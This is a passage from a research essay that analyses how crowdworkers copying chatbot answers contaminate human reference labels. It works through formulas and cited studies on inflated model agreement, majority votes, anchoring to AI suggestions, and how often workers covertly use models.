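Hard questions can also raise s, even when the models are unconnected. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, point out that two independent models will often fail together on hard questions because each is likely to fail. They therefore compare the number of shared failures with the number expected at each level of difficulty. Their method needs questions with checkable answers, but the same reasoning applies when models depart from human labels.

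Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and M and G each depart from people on 10% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, independently within each group. Each model's average departure rate is still 30%, but s rises from 0.30 to 0.43. In the running example, measured agreement would fall only to 0.688, compared with 0.664 if all items were equally hard. Difficulty alone can push s above one half only if the models depart from people more than half the time on some items. If s is well above one half, the models share a bias or give uniform answers where people vary.

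### Why the human–human ceiling barely moves

Contamination also affects the human–human ceiling, but usually much less than it affects the model's score.

Pick two labels for the same item from the contaminated reference. Both came from people with probability (1 − c)², one came from a person and the other from G with probability 2c(1 − c), and both came from G with probability c². Suppose that two people agree 70% of the time, that a person and G also agree 70% of the time, and that two separate runs of G agree 95% of the time. At c = 0.30, the agreement between raters is:

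0.49 × 0.70 + 0.42 × 0.70 + 0.09 × 0.95 = 0.7225

The ceiling rises by 2.25 points, while the score of G's close relative rises by 7.5. The tested model's score rises whenever G supplied the one label it is compared with, but the ceiling rises only when G supplied both labels in a pair, which happens 9% of the time at this rate. As a result, a model that matches people as well as they match each other appears to surpass them, with a score of 0.775 against a ceiling of 0.7225. The unrelated model also appears to surpass them.

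The ceiling barely rises at lower contamination rates. When c is 0.10, the relative gains 2.5 points and the ceiling gains 0.25, so a researcher who checks for contamination by looking for suspiciously high agreement between raters would probably miss it.

If G agrees with people less often than they agree with each other, the ceiling can fall. Suppose people agree with each other 70% of the time but with G only 60% of the time. At c = 0.30, agreement between raters drops to about 0.68. A relative of G that also matches people 60% of the time would have a measured score of 0.705, so a model ten points worse than a typical person would appear slightly better than one.

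Comparisons with this ceiling affect how researchers describe models. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, a system built on a language model agreed with three experts 95.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. The paper describes the quality of its annotations as comparable to, and overall slightly above, agreement among experts. Nothing suggests that those experts used a model, and even if they had, agreement was too high for contamination to explain the whole 3.1-point gap. If the system were level with the experts, and the experts matched G as often as they matched each other, contamination could put it at most 1.9 points ahead of them. The problem is greater where people often disagree, as they do on moral questions.

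A score above the ceiling doesn't show that the reference is contaminated, because a model that gives the most common human answer can exceed the ceiling without contamination. In one dataset that Zhang and colleagues examined, GPT-4's labels were more strongly associated with human labels than two experts' labels were with each other.

### Majority votes

When researchers reduce several labels to one by majority vote, a contaminated label matters only if it changes the winner. Voting can therefore remove the inflation on some items and increase it on others.

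Let p be the share of people who would choose G's answer on an item. With many raters, a share (1 − c) · p of all labels comes from people who chose that answer themselves, and a further share c comes from G. If p is below one half, G's answer should lose, but it wins when (1 − c) · p + c exceeds 0.5, which means:

c > (0.5 − p) / (1 − p)

If 40% of people agree with G, a contamination rate of just over 0.17 is enough to flip the majority on an item. The rate must exceed 0.375 if 20% agree, and 0.5 if nobody does. At c = 0.30, the majority flips on every item where more than about 29% of people agree with G.

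Economists would call this threshold a breakdown point. According to *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017), Horowitz and Manski first formally defined the term for data that mix draws from the population of interest with draws from elsewhere, and Stoye later noted that any claim about the quantity studied can have its own breakdown point. Here the claim is "most people reject G's answer". A researcher could calculate the breakdown point for each item and see which majorities would still hold at a given contamination rate.

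With three raters there is no sharp threshold, because the number of labels that came from G varies by chance. Each rater gives G's answer with probability x = (1 − c) · p + c, and at least two of the three do so with probability 3x² − 2x³.

| Share of people who would give G's answer | G's answer wins with three honest raters | G's answer wins with three raters at c = 0.30 | Rate above which it wins with many raters |
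|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 22% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 10% | 41% | 0.375 |
| 40% | 35% | 62% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 50% | 72% | 0 |

When people are evenly split on an item, G's answer wins a majority vote of three labels 72% of the time instead of 50%. A tested model that always gives G's answer therefore gains 22 points on such items, compared with 15 if the researcher had scored it against single labels. When people unanimously reject G's answer, voting reduces the gain only from 30 points to 22, because at least two of the three labels sometimes come from G.

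This calculation assumes that each label has an independent chance of coming from G, but a few dishonest workers can produce a different pattern. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, three people from a pool of five labeled each scenario. If one member of such a pool had copied every answer from G, the contamination rate would have been 0.20, but no scenario would have had two copied labels. The vote would then still have given the human answer on every item where people agree unanimously. With two such workers, some scenarios would have had two copied labels, and G's answer would have won the vote on those.

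Adding raters usually makes a majority vote more reliable, but contamination can reverse this. Suppose 40% of people agree with G. Without contamination, G's answer wins 35% of the time with three raters, 15% with 25 and 2% with 101. At c = 0.30, it wins 62%, 79% and 95% of the time, even though most people disagree with it.

Voting theorists have studied the same arithmetic. Condorcet's jury theorem says that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes that shared sources and opinion leaders can weaken or reverse this benefit. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) uses a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with a fixed probability and otherwise follows their own judgment. A contaminated vote has this structure, with G as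 the leader and c as the probability of copying.

Voting also separates the two causes of shared departures. If G always gives the popular answer, its labels can't change the result of a large vote, because that answer would have won anyway, but they can change the result of a small one. For items that 70% of people call "acceptable", a model that always gives that answer matches an honest vote of three people 78% of the time, and a vote contaminated at 30% about 89% of the time. As the number of raters grows, both figures approach 100% and this part of the inflation disappears. The remaining inflation comes from items on which a common bias leads both models to side with the minority.

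Nie and colleagues labeled a story "no" below 40% yes answers, "yes" above 60%, and "ambiguous" in between, and with these cutoffs less contamination is enough to change a label. If 35% of people would say yes to a story and G also answers yes, a contamination rate of 8% would change the label from "no" to "ambiguous", while changing it to "yes" would take nearly 39%. With a middle category, a little contamination is more likely to make people look undecided than to reverse their answer.

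### Correlation with average ratings

With ratings on a scale, G's answers don't replace the human average but pull it toward G's own. Suppose that many people rate each item and that a share c of the ratings on every item came from G. The contaminated average is then (1 − c) times the human average plus c times G's rating. Let r(M,H) be the correlation between M's ratings and the honest human averages, and define r(M,G) and r(G,H) in the same way. If G's ratings and the human averages vary equally widely across items, the measured correlation is:

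measured r = [(1 − c) · r(M,H) + c · r(M,G)] / √[(1 − c)² + c² + 2c(1 − c) · r(G,H)]

The numerator is the same weighted average as before. The denominator is the spread of the contaminated averages, which is smaller than the spread of either component because the two components are not perfectly correlated.

If people correlate at 0.70 with each model and c is 0.30, the denominator is 0.935. When M and G correlate at 0.95, the numerator is 0.775 and the measured correlation is about 0.83. When they correlate at 0.85, the measured correlation is about 0.80. The inflation is about 0.13 in the first case and 0.10 in the second, more than the 7.5 and 4.5 percentage points for percentage agreement.

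Because the denominator is below 1, the measured correlation can rise even when M resembles G no more than it resembles people. If all three correlations are 0.70, the measured correlation is 0.75. Mixing two sources averages out some of what is peculiar to each. If the other two correlations stay at 0.70, the measured correlation rises above 0.70 whenever M and G correlate above about 0.55. It falls only when the two models have little in common beyond what each shares with people. If they have nothing else in common, they correlate at 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) and the measured correlation drops slightly, to 0.68.

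The assumption of equal spread probably makes these estimates too low. Averaging people's ratings pulls them toward the middle of the scale, while a single model can give extreme ratings throughout, as GPT-4o-mini did on several scenarios that Schröder and colleagues used. If G's ratings vary one and a half times as widely as the human averages, each of its labels has more influence, and the close relative's score rises to 0.86 instead of 0.83. But if G rates every item one point lower than people do, the correlation doesn't change, as long as each item has the same share of G's ratings.

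*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates the ceiling by drawing individual people's responses at random, correlating them with the average across people, and taking the mean of those correlations. If individual ratings vary as widely around each item's average as the averages vary between items, a single person's ratings correlate with the average at 0.71. When 30% of the ratings come from G and every copying worker receives the same answer, the ceiling again barely rises, to 0.72. The close relative's correlation rises from 0.70, just below the ceiling, to 0.83, well above it.

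As with percentage agreement, a model can exceed this ceiling without any contamination. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* warns that models may exceed its estimated upper bounds. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labeled 168 images, and a model's ratings correlated at 0.698 with the average of all four. Each person's labels correlated with the average of the other three at 0.587 to 0.657. Part of the model's lead may arise because an average of four people is less noisy than an average of three.

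### Several models, and workers who copy on hard items

If workers copy from different models, the basic formula has one term for each model, and the inflation is the sum of the terms. Each term is the model's share of the labels multiplied by the difference between its agreement with M and M's agreement with people. In the running example, if a close relative of M supplied 10% of the labels and an unrelated model supplied 20%, the inflation is 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.15, or 5.5 points. This is between the 7.5 points that would result if the relative had supplied all 30% and the 4.5 points if the unrelated model had.

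Contaminating models also have less influence on votes when there are several of them. If two models give opposite answers, their labels partly cancel, and each is less likely to overturn the human majority than a single model with the same total share. Using several models makes no difference on items where they all agree with one another but not with most people. The inflation that remains in a large vote therefore comes mainly from items where many models give the same answer and most people give a different one.

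Where workers copy can matter more than which model they use. Suppose that the running example consists of two equal halves, one easy and one hard:

| | Easy half | Hard half |
|---|---|---|
| True agreement, a(M,H) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Agreement with G, a(M,G) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The averages are still 0.70 and 0.95. If workers copy 30% of their answers in each half, the inflation is still 7.5 points. If they copy 10% of the easy answers and 50% of the hard ones, the overall contamination rate stays at 0.30, but the inflation rises to 10.5 points. This exceeds the basic formula's nine-point maximum, which no longer applies. If they copy 50% of the easy answers and 10% of the hard ones, the inflation falls to 4.5 points.

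In the worst case, every copied label falls where it helps M. The close relative departs from the human answer in the same way as G on 27.5% of items, and copied labels making up 30% of the total could cover all of them. Measured agreement would then reach 0.975 for a model that matches people on 70% of items. Real workers could not produce this pattern by accident, but it shows that the contamination rate alone doesn't set a tight limit on the inflation.

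Evidence from political science suggests that the difference between easy and hard items is real. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave 13 models and three people the same instructions for labeling texts from 14 published studies, for example by whether a passage used moral rhetoric. On the seven tasks where people agreed more often, two randomly chosen models matched each other on about 92% of the texts that the three people labeled unanimously. Models matched people at least 89% of the time on those texts, so human labels copied from models would have changed the agreement little.

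When the three people split two to one on a text, two models still matched each other about 73% of the time. The models matched the majority on only 66% of these texts, so they matched a randomly chosen one of the three people about 55% of the time. Models therefore agreed with each other about 18 points more often than with people on these texts, compared with at most three points more on the unanimous ones. The exact figures may not carry over to moral labels, because the three people were the researchers themselves and were classifying texts, not giving moral opinions. If moral labels follow the same pattern, workers who turn to a model mainly when they are unsure will inflate scores considerably more than the contamination rate suggests.

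## What happens when annotators see a model's suggestions

No experiment seems to have measured how covert copying changes a set of moral labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) comes closest, but it tested visible suggestions. They showed paid workers a language model's labels, let them accept or reject each one, and then scored the same model against the workers' labels. Labels from another group, who worked without suggestions, show roughly what the first group would otherwise have chosen.

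### How the experiment worked

The workers labeled quotes from two sets of recorded community conversations. In New York in 2022, small groups discussed the help they had received during the pandemic and their decisions about vaccines. In Boston in 2021, residents talked about their city's problems before a mayoral election. Community partners had listed 20 themes for the New York set and 41 for the Boston set. One New York theme, "Employers", applies when a speaker mentions their workplace as a factor in a health decision. The researchers took 200 quotes from each set, and five workers from Prolific ticked every theme they thought applied to each quote.

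For the New York quotes, a control group saw no suggestions. Three groups saw the themes GPT-4 had picked, either as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", as the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI", or as highlighted options on the form. Another group saw text suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model. The Boston quotes had one control group and one group that saw text suggestions from GPT-4. In each of the seven groups, five workers labeled each of 200 quotes, which produced about 7,000 annotations in total. Schroeder and colleagues report 410 annotators in the full paper but 350 in their conference abstract, which is the number needed if each person labeled 20 quotes.

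Workers with suggestions took longer, spending 66 to 91 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds in the New York control group, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Those with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. All workers also answered two test questions about quotes with an obvious theme. They failed 11.6% of these checks, and suggestions made no significant difference. The workers with suggestions therefore don't seem to have been paying less attention, and a researcher who relied on such checks would not have noticed a problem.

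### The workers' labels moved toward the model's

Schroeder and colleagues measured overlap, which is the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that the workers also chose for the same quote. How many workers had to choose a theme before it counted makes a large difference:

| Workers who chose the theme | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
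| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Workers rated the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they knew an AI had made them. The highest figure for all five workers, 38%, came from the group with highlighted options. The paper describes this as a rise in full agreement among annotators, but the measure counts only themes GPT-4 had suggested.

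These figures roughly indicate how strongly the suggestions influenced each worker. If workers added 55% of the suggested themes they would otherwise have left out, and if the themes that fell short of a majority in the control group had two, one or no votes equally often, the overlap would rise to about 85%, 61% and 28%, close to what the experiment found. Workers would produce the same pattern if they copied 55% of their answers about suggested themes from GPT-4 and decided the rest for themselves.

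Psychologists call this anchoring, a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, especially if it is plausible. Anchoring can affect careful people too, and the extra time these workers spent suggests that many of them considered the suggestions before accepting them.

### Scoring a model on labels it helped to make

Most themes apply to few quotes, so a model could reach a high percentage agreement without ever using them. Schroeder and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which ignores the quotes that both the model and the reference leave unlabeled. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are also in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's labels that the model also gave:

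F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 if the two sets of labels are identical and 0 if they have no label in common.

The theme "Basing decisions on data" covers speakers who considered research or evidence when deciding about a vaccine. In the control group, a majority of workers applied it to only 4 quotes. The published scores imply that GPT-4 applied it to 18, including those 4, so its recall was 1, its precision was 0.22 (4/18), and its F1 was 0.36. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, the majority applied the theme to 19 quotes, 15 of which were among GPT-4's 18. GPT-4's precision rose to 0.83 and its F1 to 0.81, although its labels had not changed. An analyst who used the assisted labels would report that nearly 10% of the quotes mention evidence as a motive, compared with 2% using the control group's labels.

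Averaged over the 20 New York themes, the scores rose as follows:

| | F1 on unassisted labels | F1 on labels made with the model's own help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The increase varied greatly between themes. GPT-4's score on "Health Education & Support" rose from 0.20 to 0.76, while its score on "Discussion of post-pandemic future" was 0.81 both times.

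### Whether the suggestions improved the labels

Some of the increase may come from better labels. A worker who faces 20 options can easily miss one, and a suggestion can serve as a reminder. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels speakers' characteristics from their writing in several languages, reports that a model found examples its annotators had overlooked. In one, an Italian speaker remarked that something didn't look vegetarian, which hints at the speaker's diet. If most of the accepted suggestions in the New York data were reminders like this, the unassisted labels were incomplete and GPT-4's score of 0.47 was too low.

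The experiment can't settle this, because its only standard was the majority label from unassisted annotators. Schroeder and colleagues say that researchers who rely on assisted labels need to be confident that the model understands each theme better than people do, which is hard to verify in subjective tasks.

People miss many of a model's mistakes on questions with a checkable answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers thought an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted some of the errors. Workers caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. Everyone saw a suggested figure, so the study can't show how many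 of these errors people would have made unaided. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference, but people who were more skeptical of AI caught more errors.

The reminder explanation is weaker for moral opinions, because a worker who has to choose between "acceptable" and "not acceptable" is unlikely to overlook one of the options.

### Why agreement among the annotators rose too

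Researchers normally treat agreement among annotators as a sign of good labels. If five people working separately all label a quote "Employers", the most likely reason is that the speaker talked about work. But if all five saw a model suggest that label, they may have agreed because of the suggestion.

If 30% of workers would choose a certain theme for a quote on their own, it would get at least three of five votes 16% of the time and all five 0.2% of the time. Now suppose a model suggests the theme, and workers who would have left it out add it 55% of the time. Each worker then chooses it 68.5% of the time, so it gets at least three votes 82% of the time and all five 15% of the time. The theme appears to have strong support, although most workers would not have chosen it without the suggestion.

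Beck and colleagues warn that agreement among annotators can overstate quality when they have all seen the same suggestions. They cite earlier research which found that annotators who see suggestions make more systematic errors than unaided annotators, whose errors tend to be random.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) gives another example of misleading agreement. Its human experts and novices agreed little about the quality of arguments (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect), while two sets of ratings from PaLM 2, a Google model, agreed at 0.77. Adding three or more sets of model ratings to the human ones significantly raised the overall agreement. The paper takes this as evidence that models are useful extra annotators, but ratings that closely match one another raise average agreement whether or not they are good.

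Some researchers now guard against this problem. In *WhoSaidIt*, which cites Schroeder and colleagues, annotators see the model's output only after recording their own judgment. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the main annotator had seen a model's labels before assigning her own. The paper acknowledges the possible contamination and relies on a second annotator, who labeled a tenth of the answers without seeing the model's labels. Kappa between the two annotators was 0.49, which is only moderate agreement.

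### How far the result applies to covert copying

Covert copying involves fewer workers than openly showing suggestions to everyone. In the experiment, everyone in an assisted group saw the suggestions, and all five people who labeled a quote in that group saw the same ones. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of the studies those workers had completed. They found help from ChatGPT in about 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers made 64% of those submissions. When so few workers copy, two of them will rarely label the same item unless it has many annotators.

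In the earlier example, the suggested theme won a majority 82% of the time when all five workers saw it. If one of the five secretly copied all the model's answers and the other four worked alone, the theme would win 35% of the time. This is more than double the 16% without any copying, because a worker who copies without reading never rejects the model's answer. The workers in the experiment could reject suggestions, and their majority left out 13–19% of those GPT-4 made.

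The type of task also matters. Workers in the experiment were deciding what somebody else had said, and many had no firm view to give up. People may be less willing to give up their own moral opinions. But a worker who has decided to let a chatbot answer may not form an opinion at all. Sehgal and colleagues show that workers also use ChatGPT covertly for tasks other than writing. Of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions, 55% involved subjective answers such as attitudes or evaluations, and 53% involved fixed formats such as choices or ratings. They inferred this from the conversations and couldn't verify that workers had submitted ChatGPT's answers unchanged.

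Workers also seemed to ask for help with particular questions. About 40% of the assisted submissions included only one exchange with ChatGPT, and in the rest the exchanges typically spanned less than a third of the study. If workers asked mainly about questions they found difficult, copying ChatGPT's answers would inflate scores more than copying at random at the same rate. The study doesn't report how difficult the questions were.

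Schroeder and colleagues scored each model only on labels made with its own help, which is the most favorable case for the model. They did not score Llama on labels made with GPT-4's help, but their data allow a rough estimate. Llama's F1 was 0.62 when they treated GPT-4's labels as the reference. (The theme-by-theme F1 scores in their appendix average only 0.44, but the precision and recall listed beside them give 0.62.) GPT-4's score rose by 0.32 on labels made with its own help, which is 60% of the distance from 0.47 to a perfect 1. If those labels were 60% GPT-4's and 40% people's, Llama would score about 0.55 on them, a gain of 0.11, or roughly a third of GPT-4's gain.

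### Moral opinions, experts and newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, expert annotators or moral questions. A few other studies cover parts of the experiment, but most don't use the resulting labels to score a model.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) asked younger and older adults about two moral dilemmas. The first was whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of several, and the second was whether to stop it by pushing someone off a footbridge. After reading a model's argument against their answer, 32% reversed their judgment on the first dilemma and 37% on the second. The study had no human-written arguments for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to AI. Either way, a label that changes to match the model's answer raises the model's score. These reversal rates are lower than the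 55% estimated for themes, even though participants read a full argument. This may be because people give up moral opinions less readily, but the studies differ too much for a firm comparison.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), participants talked with a model set up to favor either moral rules or good overall outcomes. Compared with a control group, those who talked with the rule-based model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on rule-based thinking, and those who talked with the outcome-based model scored 0.67 higher on outcome-based thinking. These shifts are fairly large, but models built to promote one moral principle may be more persuasive than an ordinary chatbot.

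When money is at stake, advice may have less influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants faced a decision that affected other people. Some discussed it with a chatbot, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed what they did. A worker who labels a moral scenario loses nothing by adopting the model's answer, so the studies of stated judgments are probably the better guide to labeling.

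A model's explanation can also influence people's answers. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had 124 people classify news articles as left, center or right before and after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation. People became more confident whether or not GPT-4's label matched the usual rating of the publisher. The odds that they changed their answer were about three times higher with a detailed explanation than with a brief one. Schroeder and colleagues showed only labels, but a worker who privately asks a chatbot usually gets its reasons too and may find them persuasive.

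Experts seem somewhat less likely to be misled by a model's wrong suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with Prolific workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors gave a wrong answer 66% of the time and Prolific workers 75.5% of the time. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions. Experts may therefore produce less distorted labels, but they can't replace the general public in a survey of public opinion.

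In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered difficult questions on which the model had low confidence. When its suggestion was wrong, 61% of the participants who saw it adopted it. Yet their accuracy on these questions was 24.6%, no lower than the 19.3% accuracy of people who worked without help. The suggestions apparently led people who would have been wrong anyway to make the same mistake as the model. A researcher who checked only accuracy would see no harm and could miss a rise in agreement with the model.

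### Replacing a known share of labels

Researchers could test circular agreement directly by starting with moral labels that people gave under supervision, without access to a model. They would replace a known share of those labels with one model's answers, at random or on the hardest items, and then rescore several models, including some related to the one that supplied the answers. The test would be inexpensive because it could use any dataset that lists individual annotators' labels. Nobody appears to have published such a test on moral or opinion labels.

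*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model can be added to a group of human annotators without noticeably changing their agreement. Using a model that passes could save money on labeling, but its labels could also contaminate a human reference without showing up in the agreement figures. The test does not measure how adding the model would change other models' scores.

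Search researchers have replaced human labels with model labels on a large scale. *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation* (2024) removed 90% of people's judgments about which texts were relevant to a search and filled the gaps with labels from GPT-3.5 or Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The order of the search systems ranked with these labels was much the same as before. *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?* (2024) found that ChatGPT's labels often disagreed with people's but produced a similar ranking of systems. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) left out one system at a time, had a model fill in the missing judgments, and counted how many places that system moved in the ranking.

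These results are reassuring about rankings but not about scores, because systems can keep their order even if all their scores are too high. The results also depend on the systems being unlike the model that supplies the labels. Dietz and colleagues consider a model's labels valid for search systems that do not use a model to judge relevance. In a test of moral agreement, every tested system is a language model, and some may be closely related to the one that workers copied.

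## How large the inflation is at realistic contamination rates

The inflation depends on the contamination rate, c, and on how much more often the tested model matches the contaminating model than it matches people. Nobody seems to have measured both for the same set of moral labels, so a realistic estimate has to combine studies of how workers behave with studies of how models and people answer moral questions.

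### How often workers use models for written answers

Most studies of covert model use look at writing, because written answers leave traces that clicks don't. Veselovsky and colleagues reported a range of 33–46% for Mechanical Turk because they used two cutoffs. Their detection program estimated the probability that each summary was model-written, which was above 98% for 33% of the summaries and above 50% for 46% of them. With only 46 summaries, collected around 1 June 2023, the true share could plausibly be from 20% to 61%.

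*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study, moved the task to Prolific. On 3 July 2023, 168 workers each summarized an abstract, and the researchers estimated that models had written 33–35% of the summaries. On 23 July, they gave the task to another 720 workers and tested ways of discouraging model use. The estimate was 27.6% without any deterrent and 15.9% when the instructions asked workers not to use a model and the abstract appeared as an image, which is harder to paste into a chatbot.

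The measured rate of ChatGPT use depended as much on the method of counting as on the countermeasures. Among workers who were not discouraged from using ChatGPT, 15.8% admitted using it, and 10.9% left near-certain signs of it, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting in stray text from ChatGPT's web page. Across the whole experiment, 31 workers left such signs, but only 11 of them admitted using ChatGPT. Surveys that ask workers about their ChatGPT use therefore probably miss many users.

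Even so, when Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed around 800 Prolific users, 34% said they had used a model to help them answer open-ended survey questions. According to an account published by Stanford's business school, the researchers promised participants that an admission would not affect their eligibility for future studies. The question covered all the surveys a person had ever taken, and 40% of participants had taken at least seven in the previous 24 hours. Someone who had used ChatGPT for one answer months earlier counted the same as someone who used it every day.

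Xu and Malkin (2026) report more recent figures in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. In July and August 2025, they ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They flagged participants who copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open-ended question, or who admitted using a model. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

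The Prolific figure is based on only four flagged people, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 19%. In two other Prolific groups of 50, the researchers flagged one person in the group that took a longer version of the survey and nobody in the group that was asked not to use AI. The Mechanical Turk figure is too high to be due to chance, but it may not apply to ordinary workers. About 41% of its participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together.

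The lower figure on Prolific in 2025 does not show that model use had declined since 2023, because the tasks differed. Summarizing a medical abstract is tedious and a chatbot does it well, while writing a sentence about one's feelings on drones takes less effort.

Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, used GPT-3.5 to look for AI-written answers to open-ended questions in surveys from before and after ChatGPT's release. It flagged 6.2% of the answers from four surveys in 2021, which must nearly all be false positives, and 30.6% of those from three surveys in 2023 and 2024. If the false positive rate for human answers was the same in the later surveys, models wrote about 26% of the later answers. But the result depends on the detector. GPT-4 flagged 42% of the 2021 answers, so its results are of little use here. A stricter method, which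 flags only answers that closely resemble ones the researchers had generated beforehand, flagged 2–3% of answers in the later surveys. That figure is probably too low, because the method misses model-written answers with different content or wording.

The highest figure from Prolific is the least certain. Rilla and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, report evidently model-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions, but the only study they describe in detail is the pilot, which tracked only copying and pasting. The main study blocked both, and 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste.

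### Why none of these figures is the contamination rate

The contamination rate for a moral survey is a share of labels, and most of those labels are clicks. The studies counted other things:

| Study | Figure | A share of | What counted as model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Mechanical Turk, 2023 | 33–46% | Written summaries | The verdict of a detection program |
| Summaries, Prolific, 2023 | 28–35% without countermeasures | Written summaries | The verdict of a detection program |
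| Survey of Prolific users' habits | 34% | Workers | Saying they had ever used a model for an open-ended answer |
| Max Planck pilot, Prolific | 45% | Participants | Copying or pasting on one page |
| Drone survey, 2025 | 8% on Prolific, 84% on Mechanical Turk | Participants | Suspicious pasting or an admission |
| Open-ended survey answers, 2023–2024 | 31% or 2–3% | Written answers | The verdict of GPT-3.5, or close similarity to a model's answers |

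A researcher who knows only what share of workers used a model can't work out c, the share of labels that came from a model. Suppose 100 workers each answer 18 multiple-choice questions and 2 open-ended ones. If 34 of them use a model for one open-ended answer each, the model has written 17% of the open-ended answers but none of the 1,800 multiple-choice labels, so c is 0. If the same 34 workers use a model for the whole survey, c is 0.34.

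The contamination rate can also be higher than the share of workers who use models. On many labeling jobs, workers decide how many items to label, and those who copy from a model may label more. If 10% of workers take every answer from a model and label three times as many items as the others, they supply 25% of the labels.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) provides less direct evidence about labels. It reports a survey of 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 44 said they had seen model-written ones. That figure includes anyone who noticed even one such answer and leaves out anyone who received them without noticing. Nine of the 155 (5.8%) admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of this survey, even though they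 had a professional interest in the question and were not anonymous pieceworkers.

### Evidence on clicked answers

The drone survey included a multiple-choice question that checked whether participants had understood a paragraph. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tried them, but only 31 of the 46 flagged participants did (67.4%), compared with 90.9% of the rest. At least 15 of the flagged participants therefore almost certainly did not submit a model's answer. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people use a model for the open-ended questions and click carelessly through the others.

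On Mechanical Turk, 84% of participants were flagged, and 67% of those answered correctly. If they had all copied the answer from a model, models would have supplied it for about 56% of participants, which is a rough upper limit. The real share must be lower, since some of them will have read the paragraph or guessed.

Flagged participants also gave significantly different answers to six of the nine multiple-choice opinion questions. For example, they were more comfortable with a drone capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. These answers could have come from a model or from careless clicking, and only answers from a model would favour similar models on a moral benchmark.

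The most direct evidence on clicked answers comes from ChatGPT histories examined by Sehgal and colleagues. The histories imply that Prolific workers had help with choices or ratings in roughly one submission in 200. Even if ChatGPT had supplied every label in those submissions, c would be only about 0.005. But the study covers only ChatGPT, and only people whose histories the researchers could see. People who rely on chatbots most may have been the least willing to share their histories.

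### Programs that take surveys on their own

A program that completes a whole survey supplies every label in it, so the share of respondents that are programs is also the share of labels they supply. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for these programs among 5,200 respondents from ten recruitment platforms, using an automated check of each respondent's software environment and six behavioural signs. They detected programs in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less on each of the other platforms.

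Most of the detected programs were probably not language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that the flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. This suggests that the programs were old-fashioned form-filling scripts. Such scripts ruin labels, but they don't create circular agreement, because their answers don't resemble a language model's moral judgments.

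The low figures call for caution. Prolific funded the study, employs two of its authors and has a commercial interest in the result. The main check is also Prolific's own. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI programs could complete surveys undetected, told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the result because the company has not made the check available to other researchers. In a trial, the check identified all 125 surveys that AI programs had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. But a trial of this size could easily miss an error rate of 1 or 2%, which is larger than the rates reported for most platforms. The trial also didn't test how well the check works on other AI programs.

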